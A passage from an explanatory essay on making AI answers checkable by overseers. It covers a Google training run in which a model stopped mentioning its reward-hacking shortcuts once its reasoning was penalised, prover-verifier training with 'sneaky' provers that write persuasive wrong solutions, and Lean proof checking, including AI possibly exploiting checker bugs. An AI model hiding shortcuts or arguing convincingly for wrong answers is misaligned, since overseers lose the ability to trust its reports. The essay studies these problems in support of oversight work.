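In these experiments the judge saw only what the model presented. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and may be tempted to penalise bad behaviour that appears there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without doing the intended task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

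Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end, and the numbers would change as follows:

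| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts became four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, so the model may also have begun to use fewer or milder words for the shortcuts it still mentioned.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and contributed to no released model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

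The later reasoning had lost some of the information an overseer would need to reject an answer. It contained fewer admissions of shortcuts, so an overseer could easily have concluded that the model had become more honest.

Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy keeps the reasoning useful as evidence. However, developers can't apply it to the justification a model gives with its answer, because the overseer's verdict on that justification is the training signal.

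## Making complex answers checkable

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. The best-known method is prover-verifier training, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, so the reward could depend on whether each solution was correct and not only on the judge's approval.

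### Two provers and a small verifier

The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Training proceeded in rounds of two steps:

1. The verifier studied right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learned to give the right ones higher scores.
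2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role it earned reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

In each round, the verifier trained on solutions from all earlier rounds, so a trick that had fooled it once was less likely to work again. Both models restarted from their original state every round, and only the solutions carried over.

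The reward compared each solution with others that the prover had written for the same problem in the same role. If s is the verifier's score minus the average score of that batch, the rewards were:

| Role | Solution | Reward if s is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | s | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −s | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | s | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right | −s | −1 |

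An unconvincing solution therefore lost reward even when it was correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for errors. With the reward in the table, a small classifier could distinguish the two roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance by the end of the last round.

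The verifier's size also mattered. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. One solution from that run began with repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and gave a man's age as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

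### What time-limited raters could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. In the main test with people, 75 raters had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the raters made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained prover.

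Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. Solutions that a small model could check were evidently easier for people to check too.

OpenAI's example asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The original model gave only two calculations, 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 5 = 45. After five rounds, the prover made the same two calculations but restated the relevant fact before each one, which made the solution longer and easier to follow. This resembles the alien-disease experiments, where accessible wording removed the bias towards simple explanations.

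The sneaky solutions to this problem also changed. In the first round, one claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third, another multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a rater has to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

We know much less about how well people resist sneaky solutions, which is what an overseer worried about deception most needs to know. The main test included only solutions from provers whose task was to give correct solutions. In an earlier pilot, ten raters judged sneaky solutions, and their accuracy started fairly high but fell as the models' training went on. However, they saw the training rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. Training made the verifier harder to fool, but the human raters received no such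 training.

### The price of being checkable

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover kept half the improvement from training for correctness alone, which implies that the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

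A tax of this size could cancel the benefit to an overseer. Suppose people judging hard-to-read solutions accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, while people judging legible solutions accept 87% and 19%. On equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the first group would make nearly twice as many errors (30% compared with 16%). For every 100 problems, the results would be as follows:

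| System | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but hard to read | 80 | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| Legible but less accurate | 60 | 52 | 8 | 87% |
| Accurate and legible | 80 | 70 | 4 | 95% |

The acceptance rates are invented, but they show why better checking may not be enough. The overseer of the legible system catches a larger share of its mistakes, but that system makes twice as many. Legibility would matter more if the system sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, because its accuracy on test problems would then be a weaker guide to whether the answer being checked is correct.

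Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be clear. Their prover had to solve each problem and explain the solution in the same text, so pressure to be clear may have interfered with solving it. They proposed letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable justification. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the first model's private reasoning, which they feared could teach a model to hide its intentions.

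### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it. A translator rewrote each of the solver's solutions and earned reward for keeping the same final answer and persuading a small verifier. In its sneaky role, the translator received the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier and translator took turns training for eight rounds, as in the original method.

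The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 school mathematics problems and ran their own version of the original method for comparison.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Original method, as rerun by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The separation removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but the design made that result likely. The translator received the solver's final answer with instructions to end with it, and did so 99.8% of the time. The comparison may also exaggerate the advantage over the original method. The rerun used different models and rewards, stopped after four rounds, and did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this last restriction could be another main cause of the accuracy loss.

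The harder question is whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised. Their own example gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the two translators wrote nearly the same thing:

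| Step | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 42 | 42 |
| Today | 3 × 42 = 126 | 3 × 42 = 126 |
| Adding the two days | Left out | Left out |
| Answer | 168 | 126 |

Before training, the faithful translator had written a long-winded solution that included 42 + 126 = 168. The shorter version dropped that step, the only one that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A reader who judges by how well the answer follows from the last line would prefer the sneaky solution, because its answer is the number just calculated. One example can't show how often this happens.

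### Reasoning that helps models and tires people

Research by Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University supports separating a model's working from its explanation. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on four kinds of reasoning, each paired with the right answer. The questions were about overlapping dates, such as where else a historian worked while employed at a certain university. Separately, 100 people each rated one kind of reasoning on five-point scales.

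| Reasoning | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1's full traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of the traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on the traces that people found hardest to follow produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. Of the four kinds of trace, the program's steps were the easiest for people to follow and produced the least accurate models. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a shorter account of the same study, concludes that developers should write explanations for users separately from the traces they use for training.

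Whether the reasoning steps were correct also made surprisingly little difference to the models' accuracy. On the questions about dates, one small model reached 63.9% accuracy after training on deliberately wrong steps, 52.9% after training on correct ones and 60.3% with no steps. A larger model did slightly better with correct steps than with wrong ones (82.0% and 79.3%), and so did both small models on web search questions. A trace can therefore help a model reach the right answer without being a sound argument for it, so overseers may be wrong to read it as a justification.

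The study's conclusion is broader than what it tested. The questions needed only one or two facts, and the program's steps followed a fixed template of about two sentences. R1's traces were far longer, which could explain both why raters found them tiring and why the models learned more from them. The raters also never had to find a mistake, so we don't know which kind of reasoning would have helped them most in judging answers.

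### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, an overseer can use a program to check proofs. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem this addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, however simple, persuasive or full of jargon, and accepts a valid one even if it is ugly and a million steps long.

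Some mathematicians already use software to prove a result before anyone explains it. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company Axiom has a model that translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. People then write an explanation for other mathematicians. In Kim and Lee's system, the explanation also comes after the decision, but here the explanation doesn't have to show that the result is correct.

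The method now works on very hard problems. The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how people rushed to check it with a program he had just written. Mathematicians can also use the method on their own papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model do so.

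The kernel is software, so it can contain mistakes. Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Lean users run important proofs through several independent checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Breitner's own checker also comes with a formal proof that it works correctly.

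### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. A human reader can easily miss such an error in a long argument, but a complete Lean proof could not have contained it.

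The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This fits the idea that checking prevents errors, but it is almost no evidence for it. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that mistake would more likely than not have occurred among them even if checking had no effect.

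The code also does not always cover a paper's main theorem. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a passage in which Xena examines 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem matches only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code as proof would have relied on a simple but wrong justification for those 38 results.

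Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written code before trusting it, and notes that nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's release. A program can run some of these tests by searching for two problems that noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. A file may contain the word "sorry", which marks a missing proof but lets Lean accept results that depend on it. It may also add its own axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.

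### Reading the statement

No program can decide whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The right formal statement is that for every number n, some prime is larger than n. If an AI system instead writes that for some number n, some prime is larger than n, it can choose n = 1 and point to the prime 2. Lean will accept this proof because it is valid, but it shows only that at least one prime exists.

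A person must therefore still read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is easier than reading the proof because they are usually much shorter, but the same biases can recur on a smaller scale. An overseer might approve a neat statement that omits a condition and distrust a correct one full of qualifications. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

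Experts can also check an AI system's argument by hand and then simplify it for other readers. The simpler argument's simplicity is not a concern if people who could follow the original have checked it. This method takes scarce expert time and works only while some people can still follow what the AI system produces.

### Questions without a checker

Most of what overseers judge can be written in Lean only partly or not at all. Zhang and colleagues treat a proof assistant as one source of reliable checks, but each new task needs its own check. Such checks are seldom available for medical advice, policy or research plans.

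The asthma case shows a use and a limit of formal checking. The argument for discharge could be written as a valid proof that asthma lowers the risk, based on two premises: patients with asthma died less often, and they did not differ from the other patients in anything else that affects survival, including treatment. A proof checker would approve this reasoning. Writing the proof would at least force someone to state the second premise, which the short argument leaves out, but the overseer would still have to ask how the hospital treats patients with asthma to find out that the premise is false.
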